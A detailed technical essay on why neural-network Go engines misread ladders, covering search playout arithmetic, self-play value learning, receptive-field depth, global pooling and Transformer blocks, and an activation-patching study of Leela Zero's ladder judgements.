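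Even 670 playouts is well within the 1,600 of a self-play search. The figure of 375 is also pessimistic for a ladder, where a wrong move usually loses something at once. If the value output is 0.5 lower for the rival move as soon as the search tries it, reading the line takes only about 70 playouts.

The search can find the correct move even when the network prefers others. In one of the searches in *How LZ reads out ladders*, the small network #91 gave the atari that continued the ladder only 13%, behind two other moves with 32% and 26%. A handful of playouts showed that those two moves failed, and the search then gave the atari 255 playouts. The length of a ladder is therefore a much smaller obstacle than Facebook's argument suggests.

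### Where do the playouts go?

A simplified example shows what uses up the playouts. Black must decide whether to run from a ladder. A breaker at the far end lets Black escape, but the value output reflects this only after the 40th move. Black's only alternative is a move elsewhere, which the network rates as even, so its Q is 0. The example also assumes the best case inside the ladder, where every playout that enters follows it to the last move found so far and adds the next.

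The search must then choose the run 40 times to find the escape. The table shows the total number of playouts this takes under AlphaGo Zero's selection rule with c_puct at 1.5.

| Policy probability of the run | Value output rates the ladder as even (0) | Value output rates the ladder as bad for Black (−0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 44 | about 330 |
| 6% | 666 | about 72,000 |
| 1% | 4,000 | about 2.6 million |

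Only 40 playouts in each case go into the ladder itself. The search spends the rest on the move elsewhere.

A low probability is costly even when the value output is neutral, because the search then divides its playouts roughly in proportion to the policy. A misleading value costs more. At −0.6, the run gets another playout only when U makes up the difference. For the 40th playout at a probability of 1%, this means

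```
1.5 × 0.01 × √N / 40 > 0.6
```

where N is the total number of playouts. √N has to exceed 1,600, so N has to exceed 2.56 million. The U of the other move adds a little more.

The search's exploration term grows with the square root of the total number of visits, so four times as many playouts give a misjudged move only about twice as many visits. This may be one reason ELF OpenGo still made ladder mistakes when Tian and colleagues raised its search from 1,600 to 6,400 playouts, but they did not record which moves those searches examined.

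The middle row resembles the failure of Leela Zero #116, which also gave the run 6%. Halfway up the ladder, #116 gave White a 79% chance of winning, which is −0.58 on the scale used here. By the example's arithmetic, the run would get only about six visits in a search of that size, but #116 gave it 34. Leela Zero uses a somewhat different selection rule, and it may also have rated Black's other moves poorly. The example is therefore useful for comparing the causes, but not for predicting an engine's exact visit counts.

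The best-case assumption also leaves out the search's visits to other moves. If the value output is −0.6 for Black all along the ladder, almost any untried move looks better than the next extension because its Q starts at zero, so the search starts to try other moves at Black's turns. Leela Zero reduces this problem with a rule called first-play urgency. According to the Lc0 project, an untried move starts from the estimate for the position before it, minus an amount that grows as the search tries more of the likely moves.

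Even with this rule, xela found a position where Leela Zero's preferred moves turned out worse than expected and the search kept adding new ones. Reading a ladder requires a narrow, deep search instead. But in *Confirmation bias in neural nets*, a thread with moha and iopq, Uberdude pointed out that engines also miss moves just one step ahead because they explore too little. Widening the search might help an engine find the first move of a ladder but would make it slower to follow the rest.

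A ladder that begins inside a variation gets even fewer playouts. If four moves come before it and each receives half the playouts of the position before, only 100 of 1,600 reach the start of the ladder. That is enough for the 44 in the table but not the 330. An engine could give the run a 90% probability and still miss the escape because of the misleading value.

Reaching the end once is not enough either, because Q is an average. After 39 evaluations at −0.6 and one at +1, the run's Q is still −0.56. It would become positive only after another 23 evaluations at +1.

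This problem occurred in Leela Zero #45 when White should have started the ladder. On playout 236, the search reached a position well up the board where the value output gave White a 47% chance of winning, higher than for its top move. The search did not return to that position, so the higher value had little effect on the average. xela then let the search run for a million playouts, of which 13,831 went to the ladder and 967,909 to the wrong move.

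### Why doesn't the other player punish the mistake?

Training should correct a misleading value, but self-play provides few independent results for doing so. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) notes that the policy target is available immediately at every position, while the value target is available only when the game ends. A game of 200 moves therefore produces 200 policy targets but only one result, which all its positions share. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) warns that this scarcity of independent results can slow training of the value output.

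The result also doesn't show which move decided the game. If Black loses after misjudging a ladder, training lowers the value of Black's good positions in that game along with the bad ones. It takes many games with similar ladders to separate the ladder's effect from everything else.

The "mutual blindness" argument is that self-play produces few games that expose the error. Bill Spight, who suggested it in *Leela Zero Stuck*, later clarified that two human players with the same blind spot also have trouble learning from each other.

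If the network treats every ladder as if it worked, including those with a breaker, White gives atari, Black abandons the stone, and White captures it. White has gained from a ladder that should have failed, so the game reinforces the error. If the network instead treats every ladder as if it failed, White never gives the atari, and Black can leave the stone in danger without losing it. The data then also contain hardly any ladder positions to learn from.

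Uberdude saw opposite habits in Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo that fit these two cases, but these are one player's impressions. Counting the ladders in ELF OpenGo's published self-play games would be a better test, but the forum arguments aren't based on such a count.

Uberdude also recalled a similar gap in a program that had learned from strong human players. Shortly before AlphaGo appeared, the program trapped some important stones in a standard shape called a crane's nest. Its opponent tried an escape that all but beginners know will fail. The program found the first reply, missed the second and lost the game. Uberdude attributed this to the training games, which hardly ever showed how to answer the escape because strong players almost never try it.

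There is still reason to expect some ladders in self-play. In *Deep learning and ladder blindness*, MKyle (2018) reasoned that a network unable to read ladders should treat them as a gamble, avoiding them when ahead and looking for them when behind. Playing one out may be the losing side's only chance, and the games would then contain ladders with real results. That would fit the full-board ladders Silver reported from AlphaGo Zero's early training.

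What a network learns from such games may depend on where the players stop the ladder. In *Leela Zero Stuck*, a contributor who posts as kwhyte considered an attacker who abandons a ladder a third of the way across the board and usually does badly. The network could learn either not to start ladders it cannot read or not to stop once it has started, and it isn't clear which it would learn first.

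When Leela Zero's training system tested a new network against the current best one, it abandoned the match if it looked lopsided early on. According to moha, a contributor to MKyle's thread, this favoured networks that won quickly, often through an early ladder. moha also recalled a period when Leela Zero's preference for ladders swung back and forth, and thought the swings depended on whether recent training games contained more ladder wins or losses.

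### Shouldn't the search correct the policy?

The mutual blindness argument is incomplete because the policy learns from the search, so it can improve even when the opponent misses the refutation. If the search reads out a ladder that fails, it will favour another move, and training will lower the probability the policy gives to the ladder. moha made this objection in *Confirmation bias in neural nets*.

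Yuandong Tian, lead author of the ELF OpenGo paper, describes the same mechanism in general terms in the slides *Reproducing AlphaZero with ELF*: "Look-ahead is how new knowledge is created."

The correction works only if the search goes deep enough. In MKyle's thread, a contributor called chut described the problem as "all or nothing", saying that the network never learns the pattern if the search is too shallow.

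In the 40-move example, training can even make the policy worse. With a probability of 1% and a value of −0.6, the run gets only one of the 1,600 playouts in a self-play search. The training target for this move is then about 0.06%, so training lowers its probability even though running is correct. At 90%, the search reaches the escape after about 330 playouts and can use the rest to revise its average. The search can therefore correct the value only if the policy already gives the run enough probability.

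Self-play noise can only partly make up for this kind of neglect. Even if all of AlphaGo Zero's noise, which has a weight of one quarter, fell on the run, the run's probability would rise from 1% to just under 26%, and the search would still need about 4,100 playouts to reach the escape. The noise also applies only at the top of the tree, so it doesn't directly help with a ladder that begins later in a variation.

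The probability of running fell between Leela Zero's 5-block networks and its larger ones, but these results don't show why. In the version of xela's test where the ladder works and Black should not run, the two 5-block networks gave running 60% and 31%, while the 15-block #157 gave it 1% and the 20-block #173 gave it 5%. The low probabilities were correct in that version, but the two larger networks also failed to run in the version where running was correct.

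xela noticed that once Black had run, continuing was often the policy's first choice and the only move that the search examined. This is further evidence against Facebook's version of the problem, since the later moves in a ladder can be easy for the engine to find. xela guessed that strong networks seldom start bad ladders in self-play, so a player who has already run usually does well to carry on.

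Tian's slides show how ELF OpenGo's behaviour changed during training. It first ran a ladder and lost, then ran a shorter one and lost, and finally didn't run at all. Tian attributes the slow progress to slow "value propagation" and to there being only one long correct path.

The network may first learn to recognise a ladder's outcome a few moves before the end. The search could then stop there instead of following the whole ladder, which would let training teach the network to recognise the outcome from slightly earlier positions. If each round moved recognition back by 10 moves, a 40-move ladder would take four rounds, but the slides don't give the actual figure.

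Facebook AI thought the network had probably learned ladders by "brute force", with each extra length requiring extra training, instead of forming a general rule. If so, unusually long ladders should remain difficult, because few training games would contain them. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* suggests that Leela Zero similarly learned many rules of thumb for counting liberties, which nearly always work, but no general method.

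Avoiding ladders can also remove much of the pressure to learn them. In a set of slides, Tian answers "No" to whether the team had solved ladders, and explains that the model stays strong because it plays other moves to avoid these situations. The slides don't include a count of how often it does this. If another move is nearly as good, the engine loses little by avoiding the ladder and can keep improving in other parts of the game. An opponent who reads ladders correctly can still exploit the habit, but in self-play the opponent has the same network.

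Engines can still learn to read ladders. AlphaGo Zero used the same kind of search and, by Silver's account, ended up reading them well. Self-play also doesn't explain every failure, since the network that Ju and colleagues probed had learned from human games.

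## Is the network's receptive field to blame?

The network that Ju and colleagues probed shared a basic design with the self-play engines. In both, each 3×3 convolution combines information only from neighbouring points, so information about a distant stone has to pass through many layers before it can reach the point where a ladder starts.

The receptive field of a network unit is the part of the board that can affect its output. If a ladder breaker lies outside that field, the unit's output is the same whether or not the breaker is there. A network with too few layers would therefore misjudge long ladders however well it was trained.

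### How far do the layers reach?

After the first convolution, the numbers stored at a point depend on stones up to one point away, including diagonally. The second convolution combines nine such sets of numbers, so its results depend on stones up to two points away. Every further convolution adds one more point. A residual block contains two convolutions and a shortcut that copies the block's input without moving it, so each block adds two. With one initial convolution and B residual blocks, information can travel at most

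```
reach = 1 + 2B
```

points in each direction. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026), which still uses AlphaGo Zero's layout, describes it as one convolutional block followed by 19 residual blocks. That gives a reach of 39 points, on a board whose opposite edges are 18 points apart.

In the D4 ladder, the breaker on J11 is five columns to the right of the chased stone and seven rows up. Convolutions carry information diagonally as easily as in a straight line, so the network only needs to reach seven points to detect the breaker. Three blocks reach exactly that far. Two blocks reach five points, so the values computed at D4 would be the same with or without the breaker.

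| Residual blocks | Reach in points | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | Enough to connect D4 with J11 |
| 5 | 11 | Leela Zero in early January 2018 |
| 6 | 13 | Leela Zero in late January 2018 |
| 9 | 19 | Fewest blocks that span the whole board |
| 10 | 21 | The residual network probed by Ju and colleagues |
| 15 | 31 | Leela Zero #157 |
| 20 | 41 | ELF OpenGo |
| 40 | 81 | Leela Zero #258 |

(Some projects count the initial convolution as a block, so a "20-block" network may have only 19 residual blocks. The difference of two points doesn't matter at that depth.)

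The formula covers only the stack of blocks, and the output layers combine information from the whole board again. AlphaGo Zero's policy output first reduces the 256 numbers at each point to two. A fully connected layer then scores each move with a weighted sum of all 722 resulting numbers. The value output reduces the 256 numbers to one per point and passes all 361 through two fully connected layers. *Spatial Average Pooling for Computer Go* describes the same arrangement in the value network of another program, Golois.

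These layers make up for some missing depth. The centre of the board, K10, is nine points from every edge, so after four blocks the numbers stored there can depend on every stone. The fully connected layers can pass them on to any move. In principle, even Leela Zero's 5-block networks could therefore take account of a breaker anywhere on the board. Their capacity to do so was small, though, because anything computed at K10 had to fit into two numbers for the policy and one for the value, and those numbers were needed for everything else as well.

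### Do the errors follow the reach?

If short reach were the main cause, the errors should mostly disappear once a network is deep enough to connect the two ends of a ladder. The seven Leela Zero networks that xela tested allow a rough check. White's atari at G4 failed because of a black stone on Q16, twelve rows further up. A 5-block network reaches eleven rows, one too few. A 6-block network reaches thirteen, which also covers the other stones in the upper right corner.

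Nothing changed at six blocks. Only the policy of the 40-block #258 clearly distinguished the two versions, long after the reach had become sufficient.

Some of the errors occurred even when the relevant stones were close. The 6-block #91 misjudged a capture that was one move away. The 10-block #116 still favoured White halfway up the failing ladder, when the breaker was about six points ahead and the network could reach 21 points. Each move the search reads brings the chase closer to the breaker, so even a shallow network would eventually have the breaker in range.

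ELF OpenGo is the clearest case against blaming the receptive field, since its 20 blocks reach more than twice as far as the board requires. The frequency of its ladder mistakes also rose and fell during training, which a limit fixed by the network's design can't explain. Short reach may explain why a very small network misjudges a long ladder without search, but not why a network with 20 blocks does.

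### Distant stones start with a weak influence

A stone inside a unit's receptive field may still have very little effect on that unit. Researchers therefore distinguish the theoretical receptive field, which the formula gives, from the effective receptive field, the area that noticeably influences the unit.

The difference comes from the number of routes through the layers. At each convolution, information from a stone can stay on its point or move to one of eight neighbours. Only one route leads to a far corner of the receptive field, because every step has to go in the same diagonal direction. A huge number of routes lead to nearby points, because steps in different directions can cancel out.

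Suppose that all the weights are equal, and ignore the shortcuts and the edges of the board. The influence then spreads like a random walk, with a standard deviation of

```
√(2n / 3)
```

points along each axis after n convolutions. A 20-block network has 41 convolutions, which gives a standard deviation of about 5.2 points. Around 95% of the influence along each axis therefore comes from within ten points, although the theoretical reach is 41. A stone five columns and seven rows away, like the J11 breaker, has about a quarter of the influence of a stone on the point itself. For Q16 as seen from G4, nine columns and twelve rows away, the figure is about a sixtieth. The shortcuts concentrate the influence further, because information that takes a shortcut doesn't move at all.

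This calculation describes an idealised network before training. Training can strengthen a single route through the network until a distant stone matters as much as a near one, but that route first has to be found while the effect of a distant breaker is still faint compared with that of all the stones close by. Adding depth also helps only slowly, because the standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the theoretical reach grows in proportion to that number. Going from 20 blocks to 40 raises the standard deviation from 5.2 points to 7.3.

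### Could the layers follow a ladder?

The network also has to process the information as it travels. Eric Jang, who trained in neural networks for robotics, calls it mysterious in his Dwarkesh Podcast episode, *Eric Jang*, that a ten-layer network can substitute for a very deep search.

 A ladder is a simpler case than most deep searches, because a fixed number of layers could in principle follow it to the end.

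If the weights were set by hand, one number at each point could record whether a ladder arriving from the lower left would succeed there. At the top and right edges, it would. Elsewhere, the answer depends on the stones nearby and on the answer one point further up the diagonal, so each convolution could pass the answer one point back towards the start of the ladder. The D4 ladder covers 15 points diagonally, so this would take 15 convolutions, which is about eight blocks, or 15 blocks if each step needed a whole block. Either way, a 20-block network has enough layers, with a few to spare for recognising the ladder and choosing a move.

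Training has to build this scan through small adjustments, and a partial scan may improve the network's predictions very little. In xela's position, a scan that covered nine of the twelve rows would find an empty path in both versions and produce the same result, so it would be no better than no scan. Early in a game most stones are in the corners, so a ladder from one corner often depends on stones in the opposite one.

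A contributor to *AlphaGo Zero*, a computer Go mailing list thread from October 2017, made a similar argument when DeepMind's paper came out. The contributor wrote that almost all other features of Go are local, whereas ladder knowledge must build up through a huge number of convolution layers before it works at all. Ladders also can't be learned from simple cases first and harder ones later, as life and death can. In the same thread, Brian Sheppard pointed out that convolutions otherwise suit Go very well, because stones mostly affect nearby stones and a good local move is usually good elsewhere on the board. He wondered whether the network learned ladders late because of how it represents the board.

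The claim that ladders can't be learned in stages is too strong. A scan of three or four points would correctly judge a ladder that starts near the edge or has a breaker a few points away. Tian's slides on ELF OpenGo also suggest gradual learning, since they show a progression from long losing ladders to shorter ones. A stronger argument is that training may contain too few ladders of intermediate length to reward each extension of the scan.

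Two features of convolutional networks make ladders harder to learn. First, each block has its own weights. GNU Go's ladder routine runs the same few instructions for every step of the chase, but a network has to learn separately, in each block that needs it, how to pass the answer along.

The other is direction. A convolution applies the same weights at every point, so what it learns about a ladder in one part of the board carries over to other parts, but not to a rotated ladder. Weights that pass information down from the upper right are useless for a ladder towards the upper left, so the network needs a separate set for each of the four diagonal directions. AlphaGo Zero trained on rotated and reflected copies of its positions, which made all four directions equally common but didn't let them share weights. ELF OpenGo's ladder test included all eight orientations of each position and could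 have shown whether the network handled ladders better in some directions than others, but Tian and colleagues give only the combined mistake rate.

### Did the networks memorise ladders?

Tian and colleagues suspect that convolutional networks "lack the right inductive bias to handle ladders" and memorise specific situations instead. An inductive bias is a built-in tendency to learn some rules more readily than others when several fit the training data. Convolutions make it easier to learn rules about small patterns that apply everywhere on the board. Reading a ladder means repeating a simple step until something stops it, and nothing in the network's design makes repetition easier to learn.

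Tian and colleagues think the same bias that makes ladders hard for the network may have helped it learn most of Go quickly. They expected it to learn the endgame first, because the final score is closest there, and the opening last, but it learned moves 61 to 180 only slightly faster than the first 60. They suggest that the network's inductive bias lets it pick up the easy positions quickly at every stage of the game and then concentrate on the difficult ones.

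The paper offers this as a conjecture and doesn't test it. Its experiments vary the search settings and the training procedure, but it never compares how different network designs play ladders. It also doesn't sort the mistakes by ladder length or by how often similar ladders occurred in training. A network that had memorised cases should do well on common ladders and badly on rare ones of the same length, while a network with an incomplete scan should fail beyond a certain distance.

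Leela Zero's later networks also seem less likely to have memorised ladders. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* traces one network's ladder judgements to a very small subset of its components, which would be surprising if it had stored many separate cases. But an engine could learn a general mechanism and still apply it unreliably, so this doesn't settle the matter for ELF OpenGo.

### What does global pooling transmit?

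Networks that connect distant points directly provide a better test. KataGo, the open-source engine whose ladder solver handled Sigaty's position, has used one such connection, global pooling, from the start. Wu (2020) writes in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* that it gives the convolutions information about the whole board that would be "hard or impossible" to obtain with their limited radius.

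Two or three of KataGo's residual blocks contain a pooling step after their first convolution. It works as follows:

1. The block sets aside some of its channels. (A channel is one 19×19 grid of the numbers that a layer computes.)
2. For each of these channels, it calculates the mean over the board, the mean multiplied by a factor that depends on the board's size, and the maximum.
3. A fully connected layer turns these results into one number for each of the remaining channels.
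4. The block adds that number to its channel at every point of the board.

On a 19×19 board the size factor is always 0.5, so the second result is half the first. Each pooled channel therefore contributes only two independent numbers, its mean and its maximum.

Neither the mean nor the maximum depends on where anything is. Suppose a channel has a 1 wherever a black stone might break a ladder and a 0 everywhere else. With a single such stone on the board, the mean is 1/361 and the maximum is 1, whether the stone is on J11 or J12, so every point receives the same information, that there is a possible breaker somewhere. In the D4 ladder, the difference between J11 and J12 decides whether Black escapes.

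Pooling could still help with ladders indirectly. If the convolutions have already detected, somewhere between a ladder's two ends, that it fails, max pooling can pass this result to the whole board at once. That would halve the distance the convolutions have to cover, as the fully connected layers do in AlphaGo Zero. With two ladders on the board, however, the pooled result doesn't show which one fails unless the network keeps separate channels for them.

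Wu's examples of useful global information don't depend on exact position. One is that a player in a ko fight needs a threat somewhere on the board, and another is that strong players prefer simple moves when ahead and complicated ones when behind. A commenter on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* had visualised a smaller Go network with pooled channels and reported something very close to a count of territory, which is also a total over the board.

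Wu tested pooling by training KataGo without it for about two days. For the same amount of computation, removing pooling lowered the rating from 1,329 to 1,153 Elo, and the version without it needed about 1.6 times as much training to reach a given strength. Pooling made little difference early on, when KataGo had only six blocks, and more later, after the network had grown. If pooling mainly made up for short reach, it should have helped most at the beginning, because six blocks reach only 14 points, too few to span the board, even with KataGo's 5×5 first convolution, which covers two points instead of one.

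The experiment measured overall playing strength, and both versions of KataGo received a ladder solver's results as input. The experiment therefore can't show whether pooling helps a network read ladders without a solver.

Golois uses a different kind of pooling that keeps approximate positions. *Spatial Average Pooling for Computer Go* describes the method, which replaces each 2×2 square of numbers with its average and so shrinks the grid from 19×19 to 10×10. A second round shrinks it to 6×6. Each step of a convolution on the smallest grid covers about four points of the real board, so information travels much faster, but the averaging blurs each stone's exact position. In games that again tested general strength, the pooled value network won 70% against a conventional one with three times the file size.

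### Letting every point consult every other

A Transformer block keeps exact positions and connects any two points in one step. For every pair of points i and j, it calculates a score of the form

```
score(i, j) = q_i · (k_j + r_ij) / √d
```

Here q_i is a list of numbers computed at point i that represents the information relevant to that point, and k_j is a list computed at point j that represents the information available there. The list r_ij depends on the relative position of the two points, and d is the length of each list. The block converts the scores for each point into weights that add up to 1 and uses them to average information from across the board, an operation called attention. With suitable weights, the block could bring information directly from J11 to D4 and ignore J12, which global pooling can't do.

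Ju and colleagues built ResTNet, a family of networks that mix Transformer blocks with residual blocks. Their ladder test used two ten-block networks, one with only residual blocks and one with blocks in the order RRRTRRTRRT, where R is residual and T is Transformer. Both were trained on the same games between players ranked 7 to 9 dan.

The probe's accuracy was 59.15% for the residual network and 80.01% for the mixed one. The collection has 1,655,000 ladders according to the main text and 1,665,000 according to the appendix. Ju and colleagues kept only one position per game, from the start of the ladder, so the collection doesn't contain the same ladder at several stages.

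The residual network had a reach of 21 points, enough to connect any two points on the board, so reach in the strict sense can't explain its lower score. The mixed network had access to the same stones, but it could get information from them directly instead of passing it through one neighbour after another. This supports the explanations based on weak influence and on the difficulty of learning a scan.

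The size of the difference is harder to interpret, because outputs between −0.5 and 0.5 counted as errors. The residual network's 40.85% error rate therefore includes both wrong answers and uncertain ones, which Ju and colleagues don't separate. If the uncertain answers had been scored by their sign, either network's accuracy could have been anywhere from its published figure to 100%. Part of the 21-percentage-point gap could therefore be a difference in confidence.

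The probe's confidence is still informative. If training penalised the square of the probe's error, as it does for AlphaGo Zero's value, the best output for a ladder with a 75% chance of escape would be 0.5. The published scores would then show how often the probe was both right and at least 75% sure. The mixed network gave the probe better information, but on one ladder in five the probe would still have been wrong or less than 75% sure, whereas a beginner who follows the chase to the end should misjudge very few.

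Ju and colleagues give margins of error below 0.25 percentage points, which account for the choice of test positions but not for random variation in training, since there was only one network of each kind. A probe can show that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it to choose moves. The published example of attention in a ladder position is suggestive, because one part of the mixed network, at the move that starts an escape, gave high weight to the three stones in danger and to the distant stone they would connect to. But this is a single example from a network with many such patterns.

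Neither network learned from self-play, and each was trained on only about 154 million positions, counting repeats, compared with about 3 billion for ELF OpenGo. With twenty times as much training, the residual network might have caught up. Leela Zero #258, which has only residual blocks, eventually learned to distinguish xela's two ladders. So attention may help networks learn ladders faster without being necessary.

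### Do Transformers help in self-play?

Ju and colleagues used self-play on the smaller 9×9 board to train six-block networks, which they matched against four KataGo networks. The order of the blocks had a large effect on the results.

| Blocks, in order | Win rate against KataGo | Time per evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| RRRRRR | 54.60% | 3.1 ms |
| RRTRRT | 60.80% | 4.6 ms |
| TRRRRT | 43.90% | 4.6 ms |
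| RRRTTT | 47.85% | 5.0 ms |
| TTTTTT | 39.85% | 8.1 ms |

The best network alternated residual and Transformer blocks, starting with residual blocks. Given equal thinking time, it won more games despite being slower, and it had fewer adjustable weights than the purely residual network. The network with only Transformer blocks did much worse. Ju and colleagues attribute this to its lack of convolutions for recognising local patterns, which suggests that the bias towards small patterns is valuable in Go even if it makes ladders difficult.

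On 19×19, the mixed network trained on human games beat KataGo's networks 60.9% of the time, compared with 53.6% for the residual one. The mixed network also did much better against a program that exploits errors about large circular groups. None of these results measures ladder mistakes.

Greater strength from attention isn't evidence that reach was the problem, either. A chessboard is only eight squares wide, so three residual blocks cover all of it. Yet Monroe et al. (2026) report in *Chessformer* that their Transformer design added more than 100 Elo to Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest chess engines, so attention evidently helps with more than distance.

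KataGo's developers have been moving in the same direction. In April 2025 they added experimental support for training networks with blocks of dilated convolutions, which combine points with gaps between them so that each layer covers more of the board. A May 2026 release, described in *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS*, added experimental training of Transformers, although the engine could not yet run them.

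KataGo has since released a Transformer network. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, a notice from a commercial analysis service, says it gives significantly stronger analysis at the same number of playouts, with fewer misreads in complicated fights. The notice gives no figures and doesn't mention ladders. To find out what attention contributes to ladder reading in a self-play engine, someone would have to train two KataGo networks without the ladder solver's input, one with Transformer blocks and one without, and test both on the same ladders.

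## What does Leela Zero compute when it judges a ladder?

In 2023 Haoxing Du, then an intern at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, traced a ladder judgement through a trained network to study how the network arrived at it, which comparing network designs by their results doesn't show. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* describes the work.

Du chose Leela Zero over KataGo because KataGo's network receives the answer from a ladder solver, which leaves little to explain about how the network judges ladders. Du used the strongest Leela Zero network, which has 40 residual blocks, 256 channels and 47 million weights. Du ran it without search, so any difference in output between two positions had to come from the network.

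### Fifty pairs of boards

Du generated 50 pairs of artificial boards. Both boards in a pair show the same ladder, already under way, but only one has a breaker. Black is attacking and moves next. The ladder's position, the breaker's position and the number of ladder stones on the board vary from pair to pair. All the ladders in the main analysis run from the upper right to the lower left.

For each board, Du recorded the natural logarithm of the policy's probability for the move that continued the ladder. The average was −0.925 without a breaker and −3.375 with one, which correspond to probabilities of 39.7% and 3.4%. A breaker made the move nearly twelve times less likely.

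The averages don't show how many of the 50 pairs the network judged correctly. They also can't be compared directly with xela's test, where the 40-block #258 gave the working ladder a probability of 97%, because a move's probability depends on what else there is to play.

### Swapping numbers between two boards

To find out which parts of the network respond to the breaker, Du used activation patching. An activation is any number that the network computes between its input and its output. The method has three steps:

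1. Run the network on the board with the breaker and save its activations.
2. Run it on the board without the breaker, but overwrite some chosen activations with the saved ones.
3. Let the rest of the network continue from there, and read off the new probability of the ladder move.

If the overwritten numbers carry information about the breaker, the policy turns against the ladder even though the board has no breaker. Du expressed the size of this change as a percentage:

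```
effect = ( log p_patched − log p_without ) / ( log p_with − log p_without )
```

Here p_without and p_with are the ladder move's normal probabilities on the two boards, and p_patched is its probability after the swap. Suppose p_without is 40%, p_with is 4% and p_patched is 10%. The swap divides the probability by 4, while a real breaker divides it by 10, so the effect is log 4 / log 10, or about 60%. Measured in percentage points, the effect would be larger, at 30/36, or about 83%. The logarithm counts a fall from 40% to 20% the same as a fall from 8% to 4%, because both halve the probability.

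An effect of 0% means the swap changed nothing, and 100% means it had the same effect as a real breaker. A reader of the study pointed out that 100% would not prove that the chosen activations are the only relevant ones. Other activations may have negative effects, so the positive effects can add up to more than 100%.

Patching tests whether the policy depends on a few numbers by overwriting them and seeing whether its choice changes. The probe that Ju and colleagues trained does not test this.

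### One channel out of 256

Du numbers the residual blocks from 0 and calls them layers, so "layers 0 to 4" are the first five blocks. Replacing only channel 118 in these blocks had an effect of 79.9%. The next most important channel, 244, had an effect of 15.7%.

The last column of this table converts the effects into probabilities, using Du's average log probabilities.

| Activations taken from the breaker board | Effect | Probability of the ladder move |
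|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 39.7% |
| Channel 244, first five blocks | 15.7% | about 27% |
| Channel 118, first five blocks | 79.9% | about 5.6% |
| All | 100% | 3.4% |

Channel 118 has one number for each of the 361 points, so the swap changed 1,805 numbers across five blocks. The outputs of all 40 blocks contain about 3.7 million numbers.

Following one channel through several blocks makes sense because the shortcuts tend to keep information in the same channel and at the same board point. Du checked this by feeding activations from the middle of the network straight into the policy output, a technique called the logit lens. On the boards Du shows, the best moves stood out after about ten blocks. On average over 50 positions from real games, the result came close to the final policy only after about 30 blocks.

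The breaker has its effect much earlier, about as soon as the network's architecture allows. On one of Du's example boards, the breaker is so far away that it needs at least four blocks to influence the ladder move. By the fifth block, channel 118 already looks very different with and without the breaker.

xela's test left open whether Leela Zero needed 40 blocks to judge ladders. xela had guessed that the first five or ten blocks deal with basic shapes and that later ones cover larger areas. In Du's network, the first five blocks already detect a breaker some distance away. The 10-block #116 had twice that many, but its policy hardly reacted to the breaker in xela's test. It may have had too little training to form such a signal, or too few later blocks to use it. Du suggested examining smaller and earlier versions of Leela Zero, which could distinguish between these explanations.

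However, the breaker in xela's failing ladder is one row beyond the reach of five blocks. If #258 uses a similar channel, the first five blocks can't carry information about that breaker all the way to G4, but they could store it at a point along the path for later blocks to pass on.

### Many small contributions before and after

The ladder computation is spread over much of the network, except where it passes through channel 118. To find what produces the signal in that channel, Du used path patching, which replaces activations along one route through the network and leaves the other routes unchanged. Since information can go through each block or skip it, a network with three blocks has eight routes from input to output, and one with 40 blocks has about a trillion.

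Du identified 154 combinations of block and channel that help form the signal in channel 118: 41 in the first block, 58 in the second, 37 in the third and 18 in the fourth. They make up 15% of the channels in those blocks. Together they reproduced only 31.5% of the breaker's effect, about two fifths of what channel 118 carries. The rest must come from contributions too small or too scattered to be included, so Du could not explain how the network calculates the signal, only where it ends up.

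The computation spreads out again afterwards. The first ten blocks have almost no direct effect on the policy, so the breaker signal affects it through later blocks, and most middle blocks contribute a little. When Du patched each channel through the whole network, 152 of the 256 had an effect of at least 1%. Mapping the complete computation would require choosing among 10,240 combinations of block and channel. Du decided that this would take too much computing and produce a map too large to explain much.

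When there is no breaker, some late blocks counteract the rest by lowering the network's confidence in the ladder move. One possible reason is that this keeps the policy from becoming overconfident, but Du leaves the question open.

### A breaker signal without a ladder

Channel 118 doesn't detect ladders. When Du moved one of the black stones so that the board no longer contained a ladder, the policy changed completely, as it should, but the channel's activations stayed nearly the same. Some other part of the network must detect that a chase is under way, and later blocks must combine that with the information from channel 118.

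Du wanted to know whether Leela Zero searches internally, playing out moves inside the network before it recommends one. A few channels suggested search because their activations resembled a ladder running across the board, but patching showed that they had no influence on the ladder judgement. Du concluded from this, and from how early the signal appears, that the network reads ladders with simple heuristics and doesn't search.

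The early timing is weaker evidence than it seems. A scan that passes a ladder's outcome back one point per convolution would also finish as soon as the breaker came within range, and it wouldn't need a ladder on the board. Channel 118 could hold the result of such a scan, or of a much cruder rule, such as checking whether the opponent has a stone on the diagonal.

These two possibilities would give different results in difficult cases. A scan that follows the moves would distinguish J11 from J12 in the D4 ladder, while a crude rule might treat them alike. Other difficult cases include breakers made of several stones and breakers that fail because the attacker has a stone nearby. Du's boards contain simple breakers, and Du claims only that Leela Zero can judge at least the simple ladders.

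The boards also test only the attacker's decision. The network could use other channels to decide whether a defender should run. In Dave Sigaty's example, the 40-block #266 misjudged the position, neglecting a run that depended on a simple breaker only ten rows away, within reach of five blocks.

### Four directions, but only two starting lengths

A convolutional network has to learn each ladder direction separately, so Naomi Bashkansky and Oliver Hayman, who worked with Du, looked for counterparts of channel 118 for the other three directions. Each direction appeared to have its own breaker signal, which also formed early and strongly affected the policy. The network judged ladders about equally well in all four directions.

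Leela Zero doesn't always treat rotated boards identically. Du found that the policy's estimate for passing depends more on some rows of the board than on others, and built a position to exploit this. In one orientation, the network gave passing two to three times the probability it gave in the other three, even though the four positions are equivalent in Go. The similar results for ladders therefore reflect what the network learned from its games, not a symmetry in its design.

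This learning has limits. Du says in a footnote that the study used only two starting lengths for the ladders because the network's judgement was much worse when the ladder already on the board was shorter or longer.

When more of the ladder is already on the board, a player or program that reads move by move has an easier task, because fewer moves remain before the breaker. Du attributes the network's trouble with long ladders to their rarity in the training games, since players almost never play ladders out. That doesn't explain its trouble with short ladders, which ought to be common. Short ladders may have too few stones for the network to recognise the shape reliably.

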